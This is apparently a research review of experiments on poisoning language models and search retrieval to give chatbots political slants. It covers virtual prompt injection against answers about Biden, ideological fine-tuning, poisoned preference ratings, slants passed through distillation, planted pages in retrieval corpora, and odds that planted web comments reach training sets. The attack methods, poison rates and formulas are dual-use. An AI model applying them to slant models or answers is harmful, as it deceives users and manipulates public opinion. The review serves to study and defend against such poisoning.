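In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), other researchers planted false facts with a similarly heavy dose, continuing a model's training on 10,000 synthetic documents mixed with 10,000 ordinary items. The model absorbed five of the six false claims, including that Twitter had reversed its change of name to X after 14 days. The experiment shows that models can absorb such claims, but it provides little evidence about the risk from outsiders, because half of a training set is far more than anyone could supply by publishing web pages.

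### Political text

Fewer experiments use political material. Apart from a pretraining test on Chinese state-scripted news, the closest is *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026). Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues found 52,304 articles that exist in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, xAI's AI-generated encyclopedia, and fine-tuned copies of the same Qwen3 models on one version or the other. Simulated users with assigned political views then debated each fine-tuned model over five turns, and other models judged whether it accepted the users' arguments.

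After training on Wikipedia, a model with 8 billion parameters was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-wing user than from a right-wing one. After training on Grokipedia, it was 1.2 points more likely to accept one from a right-wing user. In a model with 32 billion parameters, the gap was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and 0.1 with Grokipedia.

The choice of political text can therefore change whose arguments a model accepts. But the researchers chose all the political text themselves, so they did not test poisoning, in which a small amount of planted material is mixed with billions of other pages. The smaller model already favoured left-wing users before this training, so the Grokipedia text mostly removed an existing lean, which some people would call a correction.

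The study is more relevant to division than a test about printers, because it measures how a model treats people on opposing sides. A chatbot that kept siding with one camp could plausibly anger the other. However, the users were simulated, so the experiment could not measure affective polarisation.

### Larger models

The largest model in any of these from-scratch experiments had 13 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are far larger and are trained on much more text relative to their size. Zhang and colleagues used 100 billion tokens, about 5% of a full training run for OLMo, the open model whose code they used. Their largest model was therefore trained on about 14 tokens per parameter, compared with nearly 300 in a full run. Souly and colleagues used up to about 40 tokens per parameter, and only for their two smaller model sizes.

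The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are easier or harder to poison. The harmful action that Hu and colleagues planted took hold more strongly in each larger model, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and they expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. Souly and colleagues argue that attacks become easier with scale because a larger training set gives attackers more places to plant the same number of documents. However, Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern with model size when they planted beliefs. Many developers now end pretraining with a stage of high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on poison is unknown.

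Companies could settle much of this uncertainty with their own experiments. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless triggers in their own large training runs, at several poison rates, and check which still work when training ends. Developers could use the same method to test a preference that needs no trigger, such as for one invented printer brand over another. That would be more informative about political influence than testing another trigger.

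## Experiments that poison fine-tuning data to give a model a political slant

Fine-tuning uses little text, so an attacker needs to supply very little. Alpaca, an early open assistant used in several of these experiments, learned to follow instructions from about 52,000 examples. One percent of that is about 520 short answers, which one person could write. Each example also influences the model more than a web page does in pretraining, because fine-tuning directly shapes how the model answers questions.

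Getting examples into a company's fine-tuning set is the harder part, because publishing them on a web page isn't enough. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, consider contractors a realistic route. Companies buy examples from vendors, who may employ thousands of remote workers with little supervision, and a worker caught writing slanted answers can defend them as creative. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, regard access as a significant obstacle, but note that an attacker could publish a free dataset and promote it until a developer uses it. An attacker could also release a model that already has the slant, for others to copy and adapt.

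### Example answers and preference ratings

Each fine-tuning example pairs a question with the reply the model should give, and training makes that reply more probable. If all the examples about a minister have negative answers, the model tends to answer new questions about the minister negatively too. The attacker does not have to state the slant anywhere in the data.

A preference rating records which of two answers to the same question a rater liked better. Some developers train a second model to predict these ratings, then reward the chatbot for answers that score well. Others train the chatbot directly to make the preferred answers more probable than the rejected ones. Either way, the chatbot moves towards whatever the preferred answers have in common. An attacker can edit the preferred answers or swap them with the rejected ones, and a dishonest rater can keep choosing the answer that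 favours one political side.

### Slanted answers about a chosen name

In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) studied the political use of such attacks. They trained BART, a model with 140 million parameters, to summarise BBC news articles and to make the summary positive whenever an article contained a chosen word, which they called "spinning". A separate classifier rated 41.2% of an ordinary model's summaries as positive. For the spun model, the figure was 65.3% when the article contained the word and 40.3% when it did not.

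In most of that work, the researchers changed the training procedure itself, which is not data poisoning in NIST's sense. In a separate test they changed only the data, adding about 80,000 slanted summaries written by the spun model to 204,000 genuine ones and training a clean model on the mixture. Positive summaries rose by 12.5 points, about half the original effect, although 28% of the training set was poison. Fine-tuning a copy of the spun summariser on clean articles also weakened the slant, leaving it only 3.6 points more positive than normal.

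Two years later, Yan and colleagues got a larger effect from much less poison. They collected questions about Joe Biden and had a language model answer them under an instruction to be subtly negative. They then deleted the instruction and replaced 1% of Alpaca's training examples with 520 of the question-and-answer pairs. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about Biden as if someone had secretly added the instruction, so they called the attack virtual prompt injection. ChatGPT rated 44.5% of the model's answers to 200 new questions about Biden as negative, compared with none of the clean model's. The negative share was 40% with 52 poisoned examples and 26% with 26.

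The same method raised the share of negative answers about OpenAI from 6% to 72%, but about abortion only from 10% to 32%. Yan and colleagues suspect the effect on abortion was smaller because the pretraining text contained far more argument about it. The number of original fine-tuning examples on a subject matters in the same way. Only seven of Alpaca's mentioned Biden, so even 26 poisoned ones outnumbered them almost four to one. This supports the idea that the poison's share of the text on a subject matters more than its share of the whole training set.

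Using a larger model did not weaken the attack. With a fine-tuning method that needs less computing power, negative answers about Biden rose from 33.0% in a model with 7 billion parameters to 40.5% in one with 65 billion. The researchers also poisoned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and 29% of its answers about Biden were negative, compared with 0.5% for a clean model. The attack noticeably lowered the quality of Alpaca's answers about Biden, which GPT-4 rated 5.3 out of 10, down from 7.3.

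### From one subject to a whole ideology

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, tried to change a model's politics more broadly. The researchers, from the University of Southern California, had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of about 6,000 questions on six subjects, including guns, race and immigration. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on around 1,000 answers that all concerned one subject and leaned one way. GPT-4 then labelled the models' new answers as left, neutral or right, and the score for each subject was

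S = (share of right-leaning answers) − (share of left-leaning answers)

so −1 means that every answer leaned left and 1 that every answer leaned right.

Both models shifted in the intended direction, including on subjects absent from their training examples. After training on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5 also leaned strongly right on science. The researchers had removed training questions that touched on other subjects, so overlap is unlikely to explain this. On economic questions, some versions of GPT-3.5 moved almost from one end of the scale to the other. Both models also shifted on a political questionnaire with its own scoring system, which suggests they had learned more than phrases that GPT-4 recognises as partisan.

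The study's best-known finding, that 100 examples are enough to shift a model's politics, holds for only some subjects. After training on 100 left-leaning answers about gender, Llama-2-7B went from roughly neutral on immigration to about −0.7. Training on 100 right-leaning answers hardly moved it on immigration, but moved it a long way on race and the economy. These 100 examples were also the entire fine-tuning set. When Chen and colleagues mixed partisan answers into Alpaca's 52,000 examples, they used 1,000, or about 2%. The lean still shifted substantially, but the study does not show what 100 examples would do in a set of that size. The researchers also say they did not try to reproduce a realistic way of getting such data into a company's training set.

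Yan and colleagues found almost no spread of this kind. Their poison about Biden raised the share of negative answers about Donald Trump only from 35.5% to 36.0%, and their poison about abortion barely affected answers about gun control or immigration. The two studies had similar poison rates, 1% and 2%, so dilution is unlikely to explain the difference. A more likely reason is that GPT-4 wrote Chen and colleagues' answers to express a general outlook. In ordinary text, a writer's views on gender help to predict their views on taxes, so a model can fit the examples by imitating a certain kind of writer. A writer's dislike of Biden is less useful for predicting the rest of their politics. If this is right, an attacker could shift a model's overall politics with examples on a single subject.

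### Poisoned ratings

Poisoning preference data gives much less consistent results. *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) poisoned 3% of a public set of preference pairs by adding a trigger phrase to the questions and editing the preferred answers to mention a chosen name or subject. It tested 22 models, with Tesla, Starbucks, Trump and immigration as targets. With the trigger present, the share of answers mentioning Trump was 96 percentage points higher for the poisoned Llama-2-7B than for a clean model, but the increase for Yi-1.5-9B was under 2 points. Llama-3.1-8B mentioned Trump much more often but immigration hardly more often. Model size did not predict the outcome either. Within the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase for Trump was 42 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 2 at 7 billion and 84 at 14 billion.

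Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate r from 0.01% to 5% and fitted the frequency of mentions f with a rule of the form

log f = k × r + b

where k and b depend on the model and the target. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model, but the formula suggests otherwise. With their value of k for Llama-3-8B and Tesla, a poison rate of 3% multiplies mentions by about 74, whereas 0.1% multiplies them by only 1.15. A few dishonest raters among thousands would achieve very little if this rule held for political slant.

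The study does not show whether it does, because Fu and colleagues counted mentions and not opinions. A model that brings up Trump in every answer might praise him, attack him or list him among recent presidents. In a separate test, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 5% of pairs from another dataset. With the trigger present, this made every model's answers much less helpful but had far less effect on their honesty. Poisoned ratings therefore seem to damage some qualities more easily than others, but Fu and colleagues did not test even-handedness.

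### A slant that grows as models copy each other

Companies often build a small, cheap model (the student) by training it on the answers of a larger one (the teacher), a process called distillation. Chaudhari and colleagues poisoned only the teacher, Gemma2-9B, by placing 25 product-review summaries that recommended an invented shop among its 10,000 fine-tuning examples. The teacher then advertised the shop in 69.4% of its review summaries, and a student with 2 billion parameters did so in 76.9%.

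That difference is small compared with the variation between the three runs, but other tests give stronger evidence that the slant grew from teacher to student. When the researchers spread 50 poisoned examples over many tasks, the teacher advertised the shop in 5.6% of answers on tasks that neither model had trained on, and the student did so in 33.4%. In another test, a poisoned teacher set children's poems in the United States 76% of the time without being asked to, and its student did so 89% of the time.

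The student trained on 5,000 of the teacher's answers, not on the original poisoned data. A tenth of those answers were review summaries. If about 69% of the summaries contained the advertisement, the student had roughly 350 slanted examples, or 7% of its training data, far more than the teacher's 0.25%. A developer who trains on the output of another company's model could therefore inherit a slant without handling the original poisoned data.

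Chaudhari and colleagues wanted to test stories slanted like propaganda, but their organisation's rules prevented experiments on political narratives. They used the poems instead, along with recipe summaries that recommended meat. The results show that a theme can pass from teacher to student, just as a fixed name or link can.

### Whether good data dilutes bad

To test whether enough good examples can counteract poisoned ones, Yan and colleagues kept 260 poisoned examples about Biden in Alpaca's training set and added ordinary answers to questions about him.

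| Ordinary examples about Biden added | Negative answers about Biden |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44.5% |
| 130 | 29.0% |
| 260 | 21.5% |
| 390 | 14.5% |
| 520 | 13.0% |

Good examples weakened the effect of the poisoned ones, but even when they outnumbered them two to one, 13% of answers were still negative. The good examples also had to be about the attacker's target, since the other 51,000 or so examples in the set had not prevented the slant. A developer who doesn't know the target would therefore need balanced examples on every contested subject.

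Adding some kinds of clean data can even strengthen a hidden effect, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pass on a habit to a copy of itself through data that seems unrelated. A fresh copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. Another copy, fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 that the ordinary model had written for other users, answered in German to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

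In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the model could link the German habit to either. It links the habit mostly to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and the habit stays invisible because ordinary conversations do not involve that task. The clean lists show the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model, where L is the fraction of the habit that appears when someone uses the name:

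L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500 for a and c, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give an L of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises L to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated examples leaves it at 3%.

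The effect also appeared with visible poison. A model trained on 600 bird names that have been out of use since the 19th century seldom wrote like someone of that period, but adding 20,000 current bird names made it do so in 72% of answers to Michael. In a test of harmful behaviour, adding clean examples raised the rate of harmful answers under the trigger from 6.7% to 15.7%. These were small models, and Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining or political slant. They mention a political backdoor that Keshavs planted in a 9-billion-parameter model in 2026, but that experiment did not vary the clean data separately.

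The results for Biden and for Michael are compatible because the clean data differed. Yan and colleagues added examples that contained the trigger, Biden, without the slant, which weakened the link between the two. Clarke and colleagues added examples that contained neither the trigger nor the habit, which made the link clearer. If an attacker plants hostile answers about one party's politicians and the developer adds fair answers to similar questions about everybody else, those additions might teach the model to be hostile only to that party's politicians. This is a prediction from experiments on birds and numbers, but it is a reason to count balanced examples on each subject separately and not rely on the overall share of good data.

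### Favour, lean and hostility

The political experiments measured how positive or negative a model's answers were about a person, or where the model fell on a left-right scale. Neither is a measure of hostility between groups. For example, an answer that ChatGPT rates as negative about Biden may be a fair criticism of his health policy.

Yan and colleagues' figures for Trump show that looking at one target alone can mislead. The clean Alpaca model was negative about Trump in 35.5% of answers and about Biden in none. After poisoning, the rates were 36.0% for Trump and 44.5% for Biden, so the model was harsher overall, but the gap between the two men shrank from 35.5 points to 8.5. Biden's supporters might resent the change while Trump's might find the model fairer, and sentiment scores cannot show which reaction would matter more.

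In a more hostile experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained their summariser to be insulting. A classifier rated 8.0% of its summaries as insults without the trigger and 21.4% with it. One summary of an article about old Scottish shale mines accused the Scottish National Party of the "bastardisation" of the area. But the researchers deliberately avoided controversial examples, and the classifier measured whether the text was insulting, not whether it turned one group against another.

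Stereotypes are closer still to divisive content. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), researchers used harmless-looking text to plant stereotypes in Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o judged about a fifth of the original model's answers biased. That share rose by 26.4 percentage points when the planted stereotype was that a religious group is dangerous, and by 61.6 points when it was that an economic group is lazy. It rose by less than 5 points when researchers planted the opposite views, that the groups are safe or diligent. This doesn't show that favourable views are harder to plant, because a judge looking for bias may not count a favourable answer as biased.

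*Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) uses a more direct measure. The researchers fine-tuned models on partisan text, had them complete sentences beginning "We are" and "They are", and scored the results for solidarity with the model's own side and hostility to the other. They also varied the proportion of training sentences that praised one side or attacked the other. The researchers chose the whole fine-tuning set, so this was not a poisoning experiment, but the same test would work on a model with a few hundred poisoned examples among 52,000. It would show whether an attacker can make a model hostile to the other side as easily as they can give it a low opinion of one politician.

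## Experiments on search rankings and retrieved pages

A search engine's ranking model learns mostly from questions paired with pages. An attacker can corrupt those pairs, or leave the model unchanged and plant pages for it to find. The experiments on planted pages come closest to testing political influence, and two of them tested whether readers changed their opinions.

### How a search engine learns to rank

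Many search engines now convert text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. In a common design called a dual encoder, one network converts the question q into a vector and another converts each passage p. The retriever, the part of the system that fetches text, multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results to give the passage a score:

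s(q, p) = E_q(q) · E_p(p)

A passage about housing costs can therefore score well for a question about rents without containing the word "rent".

The networks learn from questions paired with passages that answer them. Training reduces the quantity

loss = −log [ exp(s(q, p⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, p)/τ) ]

where p⁺ is the right passage, the sum covers p⁺ and a set of wrong passages, and τ is a constant that controls how much small differences in score matter. The loss falls as the right passage outscores the wrong ones, so training pulls each question towards its own passage and away from the others.

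A second stage ranks the fetched pages using clicks and human relevance ratings. At Google the two stages overlap, because RankEmbed, the model trained on search logs and ratings, is a dual encoder. PPC Land's *Google's RankEmbed system forced to share secrets in antitrust remedy* reports that it does particularly well on uncommon queries. Navboost is simpler. A US Department of Justice trial exhibit describes it as a measure of how often users click on a given page for a given query, broken down by location and device type. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* reports that Google's engineers set some signals by hand, choosing the thresholds after looking at the data.

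False clicks could therefore affect Google's rankings through Navboost, whose counts would change without any training, and through RankEmbed, which would change only after Google trained it on logs containing those clicks. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* quotes a court opinion saying that Google also records how long people hover over a link and how quickly they return to the results, so a convincing fake user would have to do more than click.

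An attacker could poison a ranking model's training data with false clicks, dishonest ratings, or a free public dataset that pairs certain questions with passages the attacker chose. Planting a page in the index doesn't require changing the training data, because the page only has to score highly with the existing model.

### Corrupting the ranking model

Some ranking systems learn continuously by showing a list, recording the clicks and adjusting the next list. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) examines attacks on several of these systems in theory and in simulation. The simulated systems picked five items out of 50 for each list. For a limited period, the attacker replaced all the users' clicks with clicks on one target item. The target held first place in almost every list over the whole run.

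For a ranking method called BatchRank, the researchers proved that the attack needs to last only

T₁ = 16 × L × log T

searches, where L is the number of items and T the total number of searches. With 50 items and a million searches, T₁ is about 11,000, or 1.1% of the total. A short attack has a permanent effect because BatchRank sorts items into better and worse groups once it has enough clicks, and always ranks the better group first from then on.

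The proof assumes that the attacker controls every click while the attack lasts, whereas on a real search engine false clicks would compete with those of honest users. The experiments used artificial items and film ratings, and they measured only an item's position, not any effect on opinions.

In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) used triggered poisoning on a dual encoder that searched 21 million Wikipedia passages. They introduced grammatical errors into 20% of its training pairs, which taught it to match ungrammatical questions with ungrammatical passages. They then put similar errors into 10,000 passages, or 0.048% of the collection, so that ordinary mistakes in a question would trigger the attack.

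A planted passage reached the top five results at most 1.5% of the time when a question had no errors, and between 8.8% and 52.2% of the time when it did, depending on the set of test questions. The main results do not include how often a clean retriever would have returned the same passages for the faulty questions, so the planted passages alone may explain part of the increase. But planted passages generally reached the top five more often as the share of corrupted training pairs rose, which suggests that the poisoned training data contributed.

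Developers often improve a retriever by training it to tell the right passage from wrong ones that closely resemble it. When Long and colleagues used only these close matches as the wrong answers, the attack's success rate on one set of questions rose from 12.5% to 59.9%. However, few attackers could supply a fifth of a company's training pairs, and the planted passages were random Wikipedia text with no political message.

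An attacker may not need to tamper with the training data. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) reports an attack that left the retrievers unchanged and planted up to 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection. It succeeded more than half the time even against the most resistant retrievers. Long and colleagues point out that these passages read unnaturally, which makes them easy to filter out.

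### What a higher rank is worth

A standard model of search behaviour, which Wang and colleagues also used, gives the chance that a reader clicks on a page at position k as

P(click) = χ(k) × α

where χ(k) is the chance that the reader looks at that position and α is the chance that someone who looks will click.

Suppose that 12% of readers look at the eighth result and 60% at the second, and that a quarter of those who look at a slanted page's listing click on it. Real rates vary with the query and the layout of the results. Out of 100,000 searches, 12,000 readers would see the listing in eighth place and 3,000 would open the page. In second place, 60,000 would see it and 15,000 would open it. Moving the page from eighth to second place would multiply its audience by five, whatever the value of α.

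The search engine would also record the extra 12,000 clicks. If its ranking system did not correct for people clicking more on higher results, it could wrongly treat the extra clicks as a sign of relevance and keep the page in its higher position after the manipulation had stopped.

The same move from eighth to second place matters much more for a chatbot that reads only the top five results, because it then reads the page for all 100,000 answers instead of none. The chatbot may still ignore the page or mention it alongside opposing views, so researchers need to test the effect on the answers separately.

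### Planted pages on contested subjects

In *FlippedRAG*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot on 30 questions from ProCon.org, a website that sets out arguments for and against public policies. The chatbot searched about 500,000 documents and read the top three. For each question, the researchers took between 3 and 10 documents that already argued for one side and added short text to them so that the chatbot's search would rank them higher. The arguments stayed the same, so fact-checking them would have found nothing new to correct.

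The effect on rankings depended heavily on the retriever. With Contriever, an older retriever, the altered documents for each question climbed a combined total of more than 100 places on average, and the favoured side's share of the top three rose by 37 percentage points. With the newer Qwen3-Embedding-4B, they climbed 35 to 40 places and the share rose by 11 to 16 points.

Another model then judged whether each answer supported or opposed the policy. The manipulation succeeded for 30% to 57% of questions, depending on the retriever, the chatbot's language model and the direction of the slant. Some of these successes were due to chance, because asking the same questions twice without altered documents changed 7% to 10% of answers. The results are also somewhat uncertain because there were only 30 questions. For what appears to be the same test, the paper gives a success rate of 53.3% in one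 place and 63.3% in another, a difference of three questions.

The researchers also compared a control group with people who used the manipulated chatbot. Participants rated their opinion on a scale from 1 (strongly opposed) to 7 (strongly in favour).

| Subject | Direction of slant | Control group: mean (standard deviation) | Slanted answers: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified organisms | In favour | 4.88 (1.25) | 5.55 (1.05) |
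| Corporate income tax | Against | 3.59 (1.30) | 2.70 (1.13) |
| Medical aid in dying | Against | 4.70 (1.85) | 2.66 (1.66) |

All three differences were statistically significant. They averaged 1.2 points, or 20% of the scale's six-point range, but the difference for medical aid in dying was about three times as large as that for genetically modified organisms.

The standard deviations are more relevant to division. They were lower in the slanted group on every subject, meaning that its members disagreed with each other slightly less than members of the control group did. The study did not test whether this difference was more than chance, but one would expect it when everybody receives the same slant. A gap would open between people who use the chatbot and people who don't, and on medical aid in dying it would be about two points if the effect lasted.

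*FlippedRAG* targeted each question separately. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DiscourseFlip*, tried to slant the answers to a network of related questions, reasoning that companies guard the obvious questions. For example, an attacker who wanted to change views on whether there is an AI bubble might slant answers about Microsoft's shares or the dot-com crash. The experiment covered 40 topics and 5,843 questions, with ten planted documents for each topic. The chatbot read the top five passages for each question.

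With the most vulnerable of the three retrievers, 27% to 33% of answers moved in the intended direction. Topics averaged 146 questions, so ten documents shifted roughly 40 to 48 answers per topic. With the strongest retriever, 12% to 14% of answers shifted, and part of that is probably noise. One older attack got its documents retrieved for only 0.7% of questions with that retriever, yet 4.5% of answers still counted as shifted, so its documents cannot have caused most of those shifts.

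Gong and colleagues then tested slanted answers on 81 students, using Joe Biden and the basketball player LeBron James as subjects. Among students who received slanted answers and reported their views, about 52% moved in the intended direction, while the control group's opinions stayed largely stable. Opinions of each man shifted by an average of about 23% of the scale, though it is unclear whether this average includes students who didn't move. Judging by the percentages, the groups had about 27 students each, so the estimates are rough.

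The paper describes the manipulation as well camouflaged, but its results are less clear. The researchers asked a third group to look for signs of manipulation. When the target was Biden, 22% correctly identified him and another 52% thought they were being manipulated about something else, so about three-quarters suspected manipulation. When the target was James, just under half did. Nobody in this group saw unmanipulated answers, so the study does not show how many people would suspect manipulation simply because they were told to look for it.

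Both experiments are better evidence of political influence than a test of printer brands, because they measured people's opinions on contested subjects. The researchers did not ask participants how they felt about people who disagreed with them, so neither experiment measured affective polarisation. Both also used chatbots built from small open models, with document collections the researchers controlled.

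### The BBC's test of real chatbots

In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed that planted pages can also work on commercial systems. He published an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within about a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating this to people who asked. The exercise took him 20 minutes. He ran a second test about traffic police. Both subjects were data voids, since hardly anyone else was likely to have written about them, and neither test involved a divisive claim.

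Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) discussed the hot dog test, but its title is misleading. Companies do not retrain their models within a day of a page appearing, so the chatbots must have found the hot dog article by searching. Communications of the ACM reported an earlier demonstration that also relied on search. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, put an instruction to Bing on his website, and Microsoft's Copilot then described him as a time travel expert.

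Companies already use similar methods to sell products. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain cites a study of ChatGPT's answers to questions about the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first. This figure doesn't measure how often such posts change the chatbot's recommendations.

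On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies cover AI answers. Its definition of spam previously mentioned attempts to manipulate rankings, and Search Engine Land reported that the new wording adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*, this extended existing rules without adding new ones. Google enforces the policies with automated systems and some human review, and sites that break them may rank lower or disappear from the results.

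Several of Google's search rules would apply to known influence operations. One prohibits manipulating rankings by republishing other sites' material without adding anything, and the Pravda network consists almost entirely of reposted material. But the rules target deceptive methods rather than slant, so an original, openly sponsored article that insults one party's voters could comply with all of them. The rules also apply only to Google Search, so they do not bind other companies' chatbots.

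### How long the effects last

A planted page can affect answers from the time a search engine indexes it until the engine removes it or better pages outrank it. In the hot dog case, the publicity may have corrected the error. About a week after the BBC article, an anonymous commenter on Schneier's blog posted an answer in which Grok correctly described the claim as a hoax. This is weak evidence of a reversal, since Grok may never have repeated the claim, but it is consistent with press coverage filling a data void.

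Planted pages are also fairly visible. Chatbots often list their sources, and *BiRD* (2026) reports two patterns that can expose documents planted together: they cluster at the top of the retrieved list, and using one as a search query tends to return the others.

Poisoning a trained ranking model would take longer, because the attacker must get enough false clicks or ratings into the logs and then wait for the next round of training. It would also be harder to notice, because the model might favour a certain kind of page across thousands of queries. Each page could be genuine, so there would be no single page to remove.

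The damage might still fade even if nobody detects it. RankEmbed and Navboost use only recent data, so old false clicks would eventually drop out of both if the attacker stopped. This assumes that Google retrains RankEmbed from scratch each time and that the higher ranking has not attracted enough genuine clicks to sustain itself.

### What outsiders know about real search engines

The ranking experiments all used simulations or openly published models, and there is little public evidence about how a large search engine would respond to the same attacks. Outsiders do not know what share of clicks would have to be false to change one of Google's rankings, or how many false clicks its filters remove. There is a commercial motive for such attacks, and Wang and colleagues cite press reports about Amazon sellers who paid to raise their rankings by deception.

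Obscure queries may be the easiest to manipulate. Navboost uses 13 months of click data, so an attacker would need an enormous number of false clicks to outweigh the genuine ones on a popular query. On a rare query, a few hundred might be enough. If so, data voids would be vulnerable to false clicks as well as to planted pages. Google may give little weight to clicks on rare queries for this reason, but that is a guess.

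False clicks in Google's logs could also affect other search engines. In the antitrust case, the court ordered Google to share some of its click data with qualified competitors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. A competitor that trained a ranking model on this data could inherit any manipulation Google had missed.

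## Tracing real propaganda into training sets and models

Researchers who poison a model in the laboratory put the planted text into the training data themselves, but a real propagandist can only publish it and hope that a crawler collects it, the developer's filters keep it and the model learns from it. Graf and colleagues simulated how text gets from a web page into a training set. DFRLab and a team led by Hannah Waight and Eddie Yang looked for real state propaganda in web archives, training sets and finished models.

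### The odds for a planted comment

Many websites let visitors post comments, so an outsider can put text on pages that somebody else owns. Graf and colleagues' estimate that such text has an inclusion probability of about 0.13% comes from the formula

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The three factors are the chances that a page accepts comments, that a comment survives text extraction, and that the page then passes the developer's filters.

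For the first value, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl release for signs of comment software. For the second, they replaced the real comments in archived pages with planted ones, ran an extraction program that developers use, and passed the text through Dolma 3's filters. Rules on length, repetition and similar properties kept 28.8% of the pages, a test for English kept 40.4% of those, and a program that scores quality kept 47.1% of the remainder.

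Most of these losses had little to do with the planted comments. The filters apply to each page as a whole, and 7.2% of pages passed with their original comments, only slightly more than with the planted ones. The English test removed about 60% of the pages that reached it, but it is no defence against poison, and the developer of a multilingual model would keep many of those pages.

The estimate may be too high. The 3.4% figure counts pages where the software detected comments, but not all of those pages let a stranger post. In a larger sample of pages with comments, only 23% accepted them without an account. If those were the only usable pages, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%. The calculation also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so it leaves out the chance that the crawler never returns after the comment goes up. Moderators and spam filters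 on live websites could also remove some comments.

In another respect, 0.13% is too low, because it describes a page picked at random, and an attacker would skip pages without a comment section. A comment already on a page has about a 4% chance of reaching the training set (71.9% of 5.5%). All these figures depend on one public set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

Graf and colleagues used the same method to show that poisoners cannot get text into training data through automated advertising. They examined more than a million advertising slots in archived pages and found no advertisers' text in any of them, because the ads load only in a visitor's browser.

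Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this on poisoned pages, strings of gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, but claims that one product was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would remove most of the kind of poison used in the well-known 250-document result but leave most planted opinions in place.

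### What the comments did to a model

Fine-tuning removed most of the preference that Graf and colleagues planted in their largest model, and the pattern was similar in their smaller models. The table gives the rise in each model's preference for the favoured company at a poison rate of 0.1%.

| Model size (parameters) | Rise before fine-tuning (points) | Rise after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
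| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Larger models acquired the preference as readily as smaller ones, but fine-tuning removed more of it. Projecting this onto commercial models hundreds of times larger would be risky. The smallest differences are probably noise, because the test used 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies, and the largest model kept slightly more of the preference at a poison rate of 0.01% (3.3 points) than at 0.1%.

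Comments could not supply a poison rate of 0.1%, because that rate is a share of tokens, while the inclusion probability of 0.13% is a share of documents. A planted comment is roughly 50 tokens, or 5% of a 1,000-token page, so even an attacker who tried every page in the crawl would supply only about 0.0065% of the tokens (5% of 0.13%). This may still be enough to affect a model before fine-tuning, because a poison rate of 0.001% raised the preference in the largest model by 11.2 points.

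Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could strip out comments or filter them separately from the rest of the page, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare copies of a page from successive crawls to spot new text from users. They also suggest that website owners could require accounts, limit how fast people post and moderate repetitive comments. WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comments, so changing it could protect most of them. The study didn't test any of these measures, and none would stop a propagandist who owns the websites.

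### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

The operators of the Pravda network own their websites. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language site and found that the archive held about 40,000 of its pages by November 2025, compared with 37 a year earlier. DFRLab attributes part of this growth to files on the site that list its pages for crawlers. Ordinary websites publish such files for search engines, so the files are weak evidence that the operators had chatbots in mind.

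The increase is steep, but the total is small. One monthly Common Crawl release contains roughly 2 billion pages, so 40,000 pages would be 0.002% of a release even if it included all of them. The whole network is far larger than its English site. Nelly P. (2026), in *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, counts more than 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages. The network's share could be much higher than 0.002% on a narrow subject or in a language with little text online.

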